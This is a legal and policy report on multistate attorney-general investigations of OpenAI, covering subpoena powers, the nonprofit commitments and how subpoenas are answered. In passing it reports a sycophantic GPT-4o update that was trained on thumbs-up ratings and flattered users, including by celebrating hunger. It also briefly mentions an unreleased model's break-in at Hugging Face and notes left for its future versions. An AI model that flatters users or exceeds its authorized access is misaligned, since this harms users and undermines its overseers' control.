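A company has a harder time dismissing an inquiry as political when attorneys general from both parties lead it. The attorneys general of New York and Colorado are both Democrats. Today.Az's *OpenAI investigated by 42 US State attorneys general* (2026) called the coalition bipartisan but gave no names, and it may have taken both that word and the number 42 from the December 2025 letter. Elections can also disrupt a coalition. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, reaches his term limit in January 2027, and his successor could give the inquiry more or less attention.

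A company's home state can complicate a joint investigation. In Brann's exercise, Ohio volunteers for the executive committee investigating an Ohio retailer, and a senior Ohio official then tells the other states that the inquiry shouldn't become a "witch-hunt". Later the company's lawyer, a former attorney general of Arizona, seeks a private meeting with Arizona's current attorney general. California, OpenAI's home state, could face similar pressure if it belongs to the coalition, although its attorney general has publicly criticized the company.

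The only failure on record so far in the OpenAI inquiry is a leak. The inquiry became public because someone, who could have been on either side, let the Wall Street Journal see the subpoena. A leak gives OpenAI an argument for stricter confidentiality terms and may make it slower to hand over sensitive records. The FTC's *Protocol for Coordination in Merger Investigations*, which covers mergers that federal and state agencies review together, requires an agency that learns of an improper disclosure to tell the others promptly.

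States also leave joint investigations. Kelley Drye's *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates* (2022) reports that Jim Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, withdrew the state from those he disagreed with or thought did too little for the most vulnerable people. A state can also sue on its own while remaining in the group, as some of the eight that sued OpenAI in October may have done. A state that settles early can protect itself with a most-favored-nation clause, in which the company promises to increase its payment if another state later gets a better deal. Skinner recommends these clauses to put pressure on states that hold out.

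### Regulation without legislation

Critics object that joint investigations let a few attorneys general write rules for an entire industry. They usually cite the 1998 tobacco settlement, in which cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion and to change how they advertised. Dishman notes that such settlements have imposed the kind of rules that legislatures had long resisted. Dishman is also concerned that, because joint cases usually settle, courts rarely test each state's claim, and a state with a weak case can benefit from another's strong one.

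The criticism is fairly strong in OpenAI's case. If the company agreed to measure sycophancy before every release and to withdraw models that scored badly, it would probably follow those terms everywhere, including in states whose attorneys general had taken no part. Other AI companies might also treat the terms as the standard, even though no legislature would have voted on them.

Defenders reply that attorneys general are enforcing laws that legislatures did pass. Lawmakers wrote the bans on unfair and deceptive practices broadly to cover products nobody had thought of yet. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, also argues that separate trials can be worse than a settlement. He worked on a $26 billion settlement with opioid distributors, and told a conservative lawyers' conference in 2022 that trying those cases separately would have bankrupted the companies that deliver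 most of the country's medicines.

The defenders' argument is stronger when a settlement stops conduct that a court would probably have found illegal than when it prescribes how a company must design its product. A company that accepts design requirements may have agreed mainly to avoid dozens of lawsuits, in which case its consent is weak evidence of what the law requires.

Congress can also overrule the states. NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions* recounts that a NAAG task force wrote guidelines for airline advertising in 1987. Several attorneys general threatened to enforce them through their consumer-protection laws. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the US Supreme Court blocked them from applying the guidelines to fare advertisements because Congress had barred states from regulating airline fares. Congress has not passed a comparable law for chatbots.

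## The state laws that let attorneys general demand documents

News reports of the June subpoena did not identify the New York law behind it. The two likely candidates are section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which dates from 1956, and section 349 of its General Business Law, which became much broader in February 2026. Under either one, Letitia James can demand records without asking a judge first and without evidence that ChatGPT has harmed anyone. California and Colorado, the other states that news outlets have named as leading the investigation, give their attorneys general similar powers on different terms.

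### New York

Section 63(12), as published in the New York State Senate's *General duties* (2025), lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business's "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" and to order restitution and damages. Conduct counts as repeated if it affects more than one person, so a single decision about how ChatGPT behaves could qualify. Fraud includes deception, concealment and unconscionable contract terms. The section doesn't limit "illegal" to particular statutes, so violations of a privacy law could also count.

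To prepare such a case, the attorney general may issue subpoenas and "take proof", which means gathering evidence, including sworn testimony. Section 63(12) sets no minimum level of suspicion for using these powers. They continue after the attorney general sues, so James could keep sending OpenAI investigative subpoenas during a lawsuit, when most parties have to rely on the court's procedure for exchanging evidence.

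Section 63 also lets the attorney general prosecute perjury committed during an investigation. An OpenAI employee who lied under oath to James's staff could face a criminal charge, even though the inquiry is civil.

Section 349, New York's main consumer-protection law, allows subpoenas "in connection with any proposed action or proceeding", so James needs to have a possible lawsuit in mind but doesn't have to file one. To sue, she must believe, "from evidence satisfactory to the attorney general", that a company has broken the law or is about to, but she doesn't have to meet that condition to issue a subpoena. Before suing, she normally has to notify the company by certified mail and give it five business days to explain in writing why she shouldn't. If OpenAI receives such a letter, the investigation is probably close to its end.

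Section 350 of the same law bans false advertising. An attorney general investigating a company's advertisements can usually rely on section 63(12) for the subpoena, because repeated false advertising is a repeated illegal act.

Neither section 63(12) nor section 349 requires the attorney general's staff to keep a company's records secret. Subdivision 8 of section 63 does have a secrecy rule, but it covers inquiries into public peace, safety and justice, which need the governor's approval. Officials and witnesses who reveal what they learn in one of those inquiries commit a misdemeanor, as does anyone who refuses to cooperate without reasonable cause. Nothing suggests that James is using subdivision 8 against OpenAI. In an ordinary consumer case, a company that wants its records kept secret depends on exemptions in the state's public-records law and on any confidentiality terms its lawyers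 can negotiate.

### The FAIR Business Practices Act

Until February 2026, section 349 covered only deceptive practices. If a company harmed its customers without misleading them, New York's attorney general had to use another law. The legislature said in a statement of purpose, now in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 348*, that the ban on deception alone had "proven insufficient".

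The Fostering Affordability and Integrity through Reasonable Business Practices Act (the FAIR Business Practices Act) added unfair and abusive practices to the ban. It became law in December 2025 and took effect on 17 February 2026, almost four months before James served the subpoena. The New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025) gives both the old and new wording.

New York's definition of an unfair practice is close to the federal test and covers conduct that is merely "likely to cause substantial injury", but it also counts injuries to people who are not consumers. If a chatbot user in New York killed his mother, as the Connecticut man in the December 2025 letter did, the attorney general could count her death as an injury even if she had never used the chatbot.

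A practice is abusive if it seriously interferes with a person's ability to understand a product's terms. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of people who don't understand a product's risks, cannot protect their own interests, or reasonably rely on a company to act in their interests. An attorney general might apply the reliance provision to sycophancy. Many people ask ChatGPT for advice and presumably trust that OpenAI built it to help them. If OpenAI knew that flattering answers were worse advice but kept people coming back, James could argue that it exploited that trust. OpenAI could reply that it warns users about mistakes and never offered to act as anyone's adviser, so such reliance was unreasonable.

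The wider ban also lets James ask for more. Suppose OpenAI's tests had shown its safeguards weakening in very long conversations, but the company had said nothing false about them. Under the old section 349, James would have needed to connect the tests to a misleading statement or omission. She can now ask for the tests because they may show that the product was likely to injure people. This makes it easier to justify requests about user engagement and retention, which the subpoena reportedly covers.

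The act also lets the attorney general sue a business located outside New York if it does business in the state, as OpenAI does. She no longer has to show that the conduct was aimed at consumers in general, a requirement that courts had read into the old law. Private citizens gained much less, since they can still sue under section 349 only for deception.

Venable's *New York Broadens Attorney General Authority and Embraces Enforcement-Driven Regulation* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the new framework depends less on detailed rules and more on officials' changing views of what is fair. This concern is more convincing for "abusive" practices than for "unfair" ones. The Federal Trade Commission has applied nearly the same unfairness test for decades, so companies have many past cases to consult. The abusiveness standard comes from federal financial law and has a shorter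 history, and nobody yet knows how a court would apply it to a chatbot.

James probably can't apply the act to everything OpenAI has done, because courts usually presume that a law creating new liability applies only to later conduct. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. James could still investigate that episode as possible deception, or under section 63(12), but an unfairness claim under the new section 349 would be stronger for conduct after 17 February 2026.

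Section 349 also still protects a company from liability if its practice complies with the rules and statutes that the Federal Trade Commission or another federal agency administers. OpenAI could point to detailed federal rules on children's personal data, but there are none on sycophancy. Relying on the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices there would leave OpenAI arguing again over whether its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

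### California

California's attorney general gets this power from a general law on state departments, not from a consumer statute. *Government Code section 11180*, as published by Public.Law, lets the head of any department investigate any business activity or subject that the department oversees. The attorney general heads the state's Department of Justice, which enforces California's consumer-protection laws. The section does not require the attorney general to suspect anyone of wrongdoing.

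Public.Law's *Government Code section 11181* lists the tools. The attorney general can subpoena documents, physical objects and testimony, and can send interrogatories, which are written questions that the recipient has to answer. Interrogatories are useful for basic facts that might otherwise take days of reading to find, such as how many teenagers use ChatGPT or who approved a particular release.

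When the state subpoenas testimony from a company, the subpoena describes the subjects, and the company must send the people "most qualified" to testify about them, according to Justia's *2007 California Government Code Article 2. Investigations And Hearings* (2007). An investigator could list sycophancy testing as a subject without knowing who at OpenAI does it. OpenAI would have to find that person and could not send a spokesperson who knew little about the tests.

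California also has the strictest secrecy rule of the three. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11183* makes it a misdemeanor for an official to reveal confidential business information obtained in this way, and bars the offender from holding any post in the department. The rule has exceptions for court cases and for other prosecutors. Section 11181 lets California share evidence without OpenAI's consent with prosecutors in other states who are investigating the same conduct, provided they agree to keep it confidential.

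This might make California an attractive place for a coalition to collect records. But the rule protects what a company hands over and probably doesn't protect the state's own demand, so a leak like that of the June subpoena to the Wall Street Journal would not clearly have broken it.

If OpenAI refused to comply, California's attorney general would have to petition a court. Officials could not punish the company themselves, but the court could if the company disobeyed its order. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court*, 56 Cal.2d 524, the California Supreme Court described how a trial judge fined a company $500 for failing to produce documents and ordered its officers jailed until it did.

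### Colorado

Colorado's attorney general must meet a higher standard before starting an investigation. The state's Consumer Protection Act requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient of a subpoena has engaged or is engaging in a deceptive trade practice (Colorado General Assembly, *Colorado Revised Statutes 2024*). The legislature added those words to the subpoena section in 2017 through an act titled *Concerning a Clarification of Procedures for Subpoenas for Deceptive Trade Practices*.

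Reasonable cause requires much less than proof. Complaints, news reports or another state's lawsuit may be enough, and by June 2026 there were plenty of all three about ChatGPT. The suspected practice must be on the statute's long list, which covers nearly everything because one item is any "unfair, unconscionable, deceptive, deliberately misleading, false, or fraudulent act or practice" that a company engages in knowingly or recklessly.

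Once Colorado's attorney general has reasonable cause, he can ask a company for a written statement under oath, question people under oath and examine any records he considers necessary. He can also have a product sample impounded, but only with a court order and proof that losing the sample won't impair the company's business. It is hard to see how the impoundment power would apply to a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's own computers.

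Under the act, OpenAI would have to make any records it keeps outside Colorado available in the state or pay for Colorado's investigators to examine them where they are. The attorney general can also appoint officials of the state where the records are kept to inspect them, so Colorado could ask California officials to inspect records in San Francisco.

The same power covers suspected violations of Colorado's privacy law, which is part of the same act. Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-108* lists a section of the privacy law on the attorney general's access to data protection assessments, in which companies analyze the risks of how they handle personal information. These assessments would be an obvious starting point, since the June subpoena reportedly asks about consumer and health data.

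If a company ignores a Colorado subpoena, the attorney general can ask a court to order it to produce the documents. The court may also use an unusual power to bar the company from selling or advertising until it complies. In theory, a judge could stop OpenAI from selling ChatGPT subscriptions in Colorado during a dispute over documents, but would probably try milder orders first.

The attorney general has largely free choice over whether to open investigation records to the public or keep them closed. If the attorney general compels a witness to testify, prosecutors cannot use that testimony, or information derived from it, in a criminal case against the witness, but they can collect the same facts independently.

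Colorado revised the act in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1426* (2026), as passed by the House in May, allowed the attorney general to seek sworn statements and records from people who merely had relevant information, such as former employees or suppliers, but kept the stricter test for subpoenas. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Department of Law Legislative Report* (2026), the Senate amended the bill before the governor signed it on 2 June. It took effect on 12 August, so it could not have been a basis for any demand Colorado made in June.

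### The three states compared

| | New York | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main laws | Executive Law 63(12); General Business Law 349 | Government Code 11180 and following | Consumer Protection Act, sections 6-1-107 to 6-1-111 |
| Documents | Yes | Yes, and physical objects | Yes, and product samples with a court order |
| Written answers | Neither law mentions them | Yes | Yes, under oath if the attorney general asks |
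| Sworn testimony | Yes | Yes, from the company's best-informed people | Yes |
| What the attorney general must believe first | No set level of suspicion, but the subpoena must relate to a possible lawsuit | Nothing specific, but the subject must fall within the department's jurisdiction | Reasonable cause to believe that the recipient has engaged in a deceptive trade practice |
| Judge's approval before a subpoena | No | No | No |
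| If the company refuses | The attorney general goes to court | The attorney general goes to court | The attorney general goes to court, which may also restrict sales |
| Confidentiality | No secrecy rule in either law | Unauthorized disclosure is a misdemeanor | Mostly at the attorney general's discretion |
| Sharing with other states | Neither law mentions it | Yes, if the other office agrees to confidentiality | No general rule, but another state's officials may inspect records kept there |

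These differences give a coalition some reason to choose carefully which state sends the subpoena. If New York sends it, the group avoids any argument about whether Colorado had reasonable cause. California's law has clearer rules on written questions and sharing evidence, but under it officials who mishandled OpenAI's records would face criminal penalties. New York may simply have sent the June subpoena because its lawyers were doing most of the work.

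### Why the states need not prove harm first

If attorneys general had to prove harm before demanding records, they could seldom investigate a company like OpenAI, because the company holds most of the evidence. For example, a state investigating whether ChatGPT's flattery makes some users' delusions worse would have complaints, news reports and what its staff can learn by using the product, but OpenAI has the chat logs, the test results and any warnings from its employees.

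A company can also sometimes violate these laws without harming anyone. New York's attorney general can sue over a practice that is only "likely to cause" substantial injury, or one that a company is "about to engage in". A misleading advertisement can be illegal before anyone has lost money by believing it. Requiring proof of injury for a subpoena would make little sense when the state might not need that proof to win the lawsuit.

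The low threshold makes it easier for an attorney general to investigate a company for political reasons, or to impose heavy legal costs on one that has done nothing wrong. Colorado's reasonable-cause rule offers some protection, while New York's and California's laws rely more on later checks.

The most important check is that a company can refuse a demand and make the attorney general go to court. A judge can then reject or narrow a demand that is too vague, too burdensome or unrelated to anything the office may investigate. James could reasonably ask how OpenAI tests ChatGPT for sycophancy, but she would have a harder time justifying a request for everything about its military contracts unless she could connect them to a suspected violation of New York law. OpenAI can also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and it has constitutional protection against unreasonable searches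 and interference with speech.

Money and staff also limit the states. An office that demands ten million pages has to read or at least search them, and few attorneys general have many lawyers who understand how a language model works. A narrower request is often more useful to the state and easier for a court to approve.

### California's and Delaware's power over the nonprofit

California and Delaware can also ask OpenAI whether it is serving its charitable purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business that sells ChatGPT. Charities have to use their assets for their stated mission. The foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Because the public can't easily enforce this duty itself, the attorney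 general does so on its behalf.

Delaware has this authority because OpenAI incorporated the nonprofit there, and California has it because the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets in the state. Under a separate California law on charities, the attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, summon people to testify under oath and require them to bring records. The attorney general can use these powers even if no customer was harmed and OpenAI misled no one.

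The two states had their greatest influence when OpenAI reorganized itself to attract more investment. The company had planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different plan, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Between them, they obtained several commitments:

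- The foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require the business to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business.
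- OpenAI will give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.
- OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

The commitment on halting releases goes further than anything a consumer-protection law requires in advance. But it gives the power to halt them to a committee of the foundation, not to Bonta or Jennings. When the reorganization took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business. Someone who serves on both boards may be reluctant to delay a product that the business wants to sell. OpenAI agreed that, within a year, at least two directors would serve only on the foundation's board, which helps a little.

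Other states, including New York, lack this power over OpenAI because they did not charter its nonprofit and do not host its main operations. New York's attorney general has used the equivalent power over organizations that New York did charter. James could sue the National Rifle Association in 2020 over its executives' spending because it has had a New York charter since 1871, even though its headquarters are in Virginia.

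James and the other attorneys general could still obtain some of the same facts through consumer law. If OpenAI told the public that an independent committee could stop an unsafe release, but internal records showed the committee never received the information it needed to do so, any state where people relied on that statement could investigate it as possible deception.

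## What the subpoena asks for, and how a company answers it

The public knows the June subpoena mainly from the Wall Street Journal's one-sentence list of its subjects, which Political Wire quoted. Nobody has published the requests, so outsiders can only infer which records they cover, mainly from OpenAI's statements and from lawsuits against the company.

### The reported subjects

"Advertising" could mean OpenAI's advertisements for ChatGPT or the ones other companies pay to show inside it. If Letitia James is asking about OpenAI's own advertisements, she would want the drafts and any test results behind claims that ChatGPT is safe or accurate, to learn whether the claims were true. If she is asking about paid advertisements inside ChatGPT, she would want the contracts and the rules for matching an advertisement to a conversation. Those records would show whether OpenAI uses what people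 confide in the chatbot to sell them things.

OpenAI probably has figures on engagement and retention, such as how often people return and how long they stay. It also runs A/B tests, in which small groups of users try a new version so the company can compare their reactions and habits with other users'. James would probably want the results, along with the targets managers set for their teams, to find out whether OpenAI kept a feature because it brought people back, even after employees had warned that it harmed some of them.

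Health data matters because people tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. The relevant records would include deletion schedules, privacy reviews and contracts with outside firms, which could show whether OpenAI handled the data as it promised. Private lawsuits suggest where an investigator might look. One user, Amargo Couture, alleges that tracking code on the ChatGPT site passed her questions about health and money to Meta and Google. OpenAI replies that she agreed to its privacy policy, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported in September that two other users allege workers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent.

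The most useful records on minors may concern the software OpenAI uses to predict a user's age. Such software can mistake a child for an adult or an adult for a child, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Records of OpenAI's tests should show how many children it expected to treat as adults, and who decided the number was acceptable. Less is public about seniors. Complaints about scams or emotional dependence would be relevant, as would any research on older users. If OpenAI had done no such research, James might ask why.

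"Deep learning models" is the broadest subject, since nearly everything OpenAI sells depends on one. A sensible request would start with a list of model versions, with the release date, training changes and test results for each. Without that list, an investigator who receives a complaint about a conversation in March can't tell which model the user was talking to or what OpenAI knew about that model.

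Company policies would include the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and internal rules on dangerous users. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the shooter had opened another account, and that Sam Altman later apologized that the company had not told the police about the first. The policy in force in June 2025 and the notes on the decision not to tell the police would show whether employees broke the rules or the rules themselves were bad.

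### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has already published a detailed account of a sycophancy failure in an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using in the spring of 2025.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several measures, called reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

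For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. This change and several others had each looked helpful alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

By OpenAI's account, the model flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

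OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

An investigator would be most interested in what happened before the release. The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in its A/B test liked it. But some of the company's expert testers, who try out each model in sessions it calls "vibe checks", thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although employees had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called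 that decision "the wrong call".

The testers' notes would show how serious their doubts were. OpenAI would benefit if they had written that the tone seemed odd, but a note that the model had encouraged a delusion would help the states. James would also want the full A/B test results, the messages in which managers approved the release, the earlier discussions of sycophancy, and the complaints that arrived that weekend.

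The drafts of OpenAI's public explanations could matter too. The first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts, which OpenAI disclosed in a second account later the same week. That account is unusually frank, but OpenAI wrote it within days of the episode and chose what to include.

In the second account, OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release. Records from later releases would show whether it did. The quick withdrawal counts in OpenAI's favor, but releasing another sycophantic model after making those promises would be harder to defend.

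### Alabama's subpoena as an example

In August 2026, Steve Marshall of Alabama issued a subpoena over the July break-in at Hugging Face. It is a guide to the form of the June subpoena but not to its contents, because it belongs to a separate inquiry.

Much of the breadth of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) comes from its definitions. ("Duces tecum" is Latin for "bring with you".) "OpenAI" covers six named entities, including the nonprofit foundation, along with their employees and board members. A record relates to a subject if it is "relevant in any way", and every draft that differs from the final version counts as a separate document. The subpoena also defines "and" and "or" so as "to render these Requests as broad as possible".

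The subpoena sets no overall time period. The requests about the July break-in have a natural limit, but others don't. Request 8 asks for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, which The Next Web noted could go back to the company's founding. Many investigative subpoenas set a start date, and the June subpoena may too.

Some of the requests are for names, and one is for a written description of OpenAI's safety measures. Most are for "all" documents or materials on a subject, such as other break-ins by OpenAI's models, or notes that a model apparently left for future versions of itself. Request 10 is easier to meet, because it covers only documents "sufficient to ascertain" the harm from the break-in. A few reports might satisfy it, while a request for "all documents" on the same question could mean searching hundreds of employees'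 email.

The subpoena's instructions let OpenAI black out legally privileged passages, but its appendix says, "No portion of any Document shall be masked". OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably begin by asking which instruction applies. Marshall's lawyers evidently adapted a template, as most lawyers do, and the form for OpenAI's sworn statement still has a printed date of 2025.

Alabama allowed three and a half weeks. A large company can rarely finish a search this broad in that time, so the main effect of the deadline is that its lawyers start negotiating. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would send the authorities a technical report. Marshall could use such a report to narrow his requests, but it would contain OpenAI's conclusions and not necessarily the records behind them.

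### How a company responds

A company that receives a subpoena first has to stop deleting records that might be relevant. Its lawyers tell employees what to keep, and its engineers turn off automatic deletion. The duty to preserve records can begin before any subpoena arrives. Fifteen attorneys general sent Altman a letter on 3 August about the Hugging Face break-in, listing 11 categories of material to preserve (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They warned that failing to preserve it could lead to "spoliation sanctions", the penalties courts impose for losing or destroying evidence.

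An AI company has to preserve model versions and system prompts as well as email and memos. If James wanted an expert to measure how sycophantic the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was, the expert couldn't rely on OpenAI's announcements and would need that version of the model and its system prompt.

Lawyers for both sides then negotiate the scope of the demand. The company explains what records it has and what they would cost to collect, and the state decides what it needs most. In Alabama's case, OpenAI might offer the names of employees who had complained in writing about cybersecurity tests since 2025, instead of the names of everyone who had ever raised a concern about any test. Lawyers usually put such compromises in writing to avoid later disputes over the terms. If they can't agree, either side can go to court.

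The state is at a disadvantage in these talks because it has to rely on the company's description of its own systems. In July 2026 the New York Times and the other news organizations suing OpenAI over copyright asked a federal judge to punish the company over a similar problem. They accused it of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI had argued that it could not search the training data and that searching the chat logs would be a heavy burden.

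According to a Ukrainian report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), the accusation grew out of an engineer's testimony in April. The engineer allegedly revealed that OpenAI had already searched its training data and assembled a database of about 78 million anonymized conversations. This is one side's version in a hard-fought case, but it gives James a good reason to question someone under oath about how OpenAI stores and searches its data before she agrees to narrow a request.

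Next the lawyers choose custodians, the people whose files the company will search. For the GPT-4o update, these might include the expert testers, the researchers who chose the reward signals, and the managers who approved the release. Each custodian can add tens of thousands of messages, so companies try to keep the list short. States often accept a short list at first and add names that turn up in the early documents.

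The lawyers also agree on search terms, and poorly chosen terms can miss the best evidence. A search for "sycophancy" would not find a tester's remark that the model felt slightly off, or messages that used the slang "glazing". "Vibe check" and "thumbs-up" might work better. OpenAI could also have a language model search the files by meaning, though the states would want to check what it left out. Search terms don't work well for dashboards and test databases, which engineers have to export separately.

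The company then hands over the records in batches. Alabama's instructions call these "waves" and require OpenAI to number every page and label every disk. OpenAI must also supply about 60 details for each file, including whose files it came from, when someone last changed it and which search terms it matched. The first batch often consists of policies and organization charts, which are easy to collect and help the state choose custodians. Emails and chat messages take longer because lawyers have to check them for privileged material.

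If a company withholds a document as privileged, it has to list the document in a privilege log. Alabama asks for each entry to give the document's type, date, subject, author and recipients, and the reason for withholding it. The log can help investigators even if they never see the documents. If one showed that a dozen managers had written to OpenAI's lawyers about sycophancy two days before the GPT-4o release, James would know whom to question.

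When the company finishes its response, someone has to swear that the search was thorough. Alabama's form requires OpenAI to name everyone who prepared the response and everyone who could testify that it is complete. The state can then question witnesses under oath, usually after its lawyers have read enough to know what to ask. A tester could explain what "slightly off" meant, and a manager could explain why the user figures outweighed the testers' doubts. The states will probably also want to hear from former employees, who may be freer to criticize the company.

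### Privileged documents and trade secrets

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. If an OpenAI manager asked the company's lawyers whether it could lawfully advertise ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, OpenAI could withhold the question and the answer. It could not withhold a safety test just because someone had copied a lawyer on the email containing it, or use the privilege to hide the facts the manager described. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that lawyers and their helpers prepare for a lawsuit.

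Whether internal reviews are privileged is harder to determine. After a serious incident, a company often has its lawyers direct the review, partly so that it can claim privilege over the findings. Courts usually ask whether the company wanted legal advice or would have done the review anyway to fix its product. OpenAI's published account of the GPT-4o update reads like an engineering review, so the company would struggle to withhold all of the underlying work. Its lawyers' analysis of whether users might sue would be much better protected.

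Lawyers' conversations with ChatGPT can also be protected from disclosure. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors, OpenAI demanded the prompts that the authors' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT. A federal judge decided that the prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking and protected all except those the authors had relied on in their complaint, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers presumably use ChatGPT too, and the company could make the same argument about their prompts.

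Trade secrets get weaker protection than privileged documents. A company generally has to hand them over if they are relevant, but it can ask the state to limit who sees them. The sworn statement in Alabama's subpoena allows OpenAI to withhold documents only for a legal privilege, not because they contain trade secrets. OpenAI's most valuable secrets probably include its training methods and the exact weight it gives each reward signal, and an investigator would need that same information to understand how sycophancy arose. The usual compromise is to let a few named lawyers and experts read such material under strict conditions, sometimes only on the company's own computers.

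In Alabama's seventh request, Marshall asked for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model that took part in the break-in. Read literally, that could include the enormous file of numbers that makes the model work. OpenAI would have a strong case for refusing to give the state a copy of a system that had broken into another company, especially since Alabama asked for everything on DVDs or hard drives. Supervised access to the model would let investigators answer most of their questions with much less risk.

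### Users' conversations

Conversations with ChatGPT may be the best evidence of how it affects people, but they are the hardest records for a state to get. They belong to users who are not under investigation and who may have told the chatbot about an illness, an affair or a crime.

The main legal obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts when companies may reveal the contents of people's messages. It applies to electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and to remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. The act has no exception for civil lawsuits, so courts have refused to make email and social media companies hand over users' messages in response to private subpoenas.

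A government can demand messages with a warrant, which a judge issues when there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The act's text also lets a state agency get some stored messages with an administrative subpoena if it notifies the user first. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, and large technology companies have generally insisted on one since. OpenAI's policy is to give users' content to law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". This is a problem for James because her inquiry appears to be civil. If the act applies, she could still use a subpoena to get basic account records, such as a user's name and session times.

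Whether the act covers chatbots is unsettled, because Congress wrote it for messages that a company carries from one person to another, and a ChatGPT user is writing to the company's own machine. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, replies that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years. She adds that federal agents cited the act when applying for a warrant to search OpenAI's records, but concedes they may have copied a standard form. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of lawyers also thought the act probably covers many chatbots.

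The best argument on the other side comes from a state appeals court's 2024 decision in a murder case, published on the California Courts website. The court held that the act doesn't cover Snap and Meta because they use their customers' messages for their own business purposes. The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI, which uses many conversations to improve its models. However, the decision may not last. The case went to the California Supreme Court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) records its brief urging the judges to take the opposite view. If the appeals court's rule were applied generally, it could also remove the act's protection from most free email.

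In lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, among other laws, in seeking to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reported. She ordered the logs made public on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

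The ruling helps the states, but less than it might seem to. Corley decided whether the public could read logs that were already part of a court case, not whether OpenAI had to give them to a government. She ruled against OpenAI because it had failed to prove its point, so a better argument could succeed next time. A judge in New York also would not have to follow her ruling.

In the copyright cases, courts have made OpenAI keep and produce conversations on a far larger scale. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered it to preserve all ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this would mean keeping billions of conversations against users' wishes. A district judge upheld the order, which stopped applying to new conversations that September.

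The news organizations also asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI bargained them down to 20 million, then objected to producing those on privacy grounds. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection, partly because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones the police had tapped. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* concluded that courts will expect companies to remove identifying details and limit access, and will not let them withhold everything. But the court also called OpenAI's first version of the sample unusable because the company had blacked out so much, according to Сизов.

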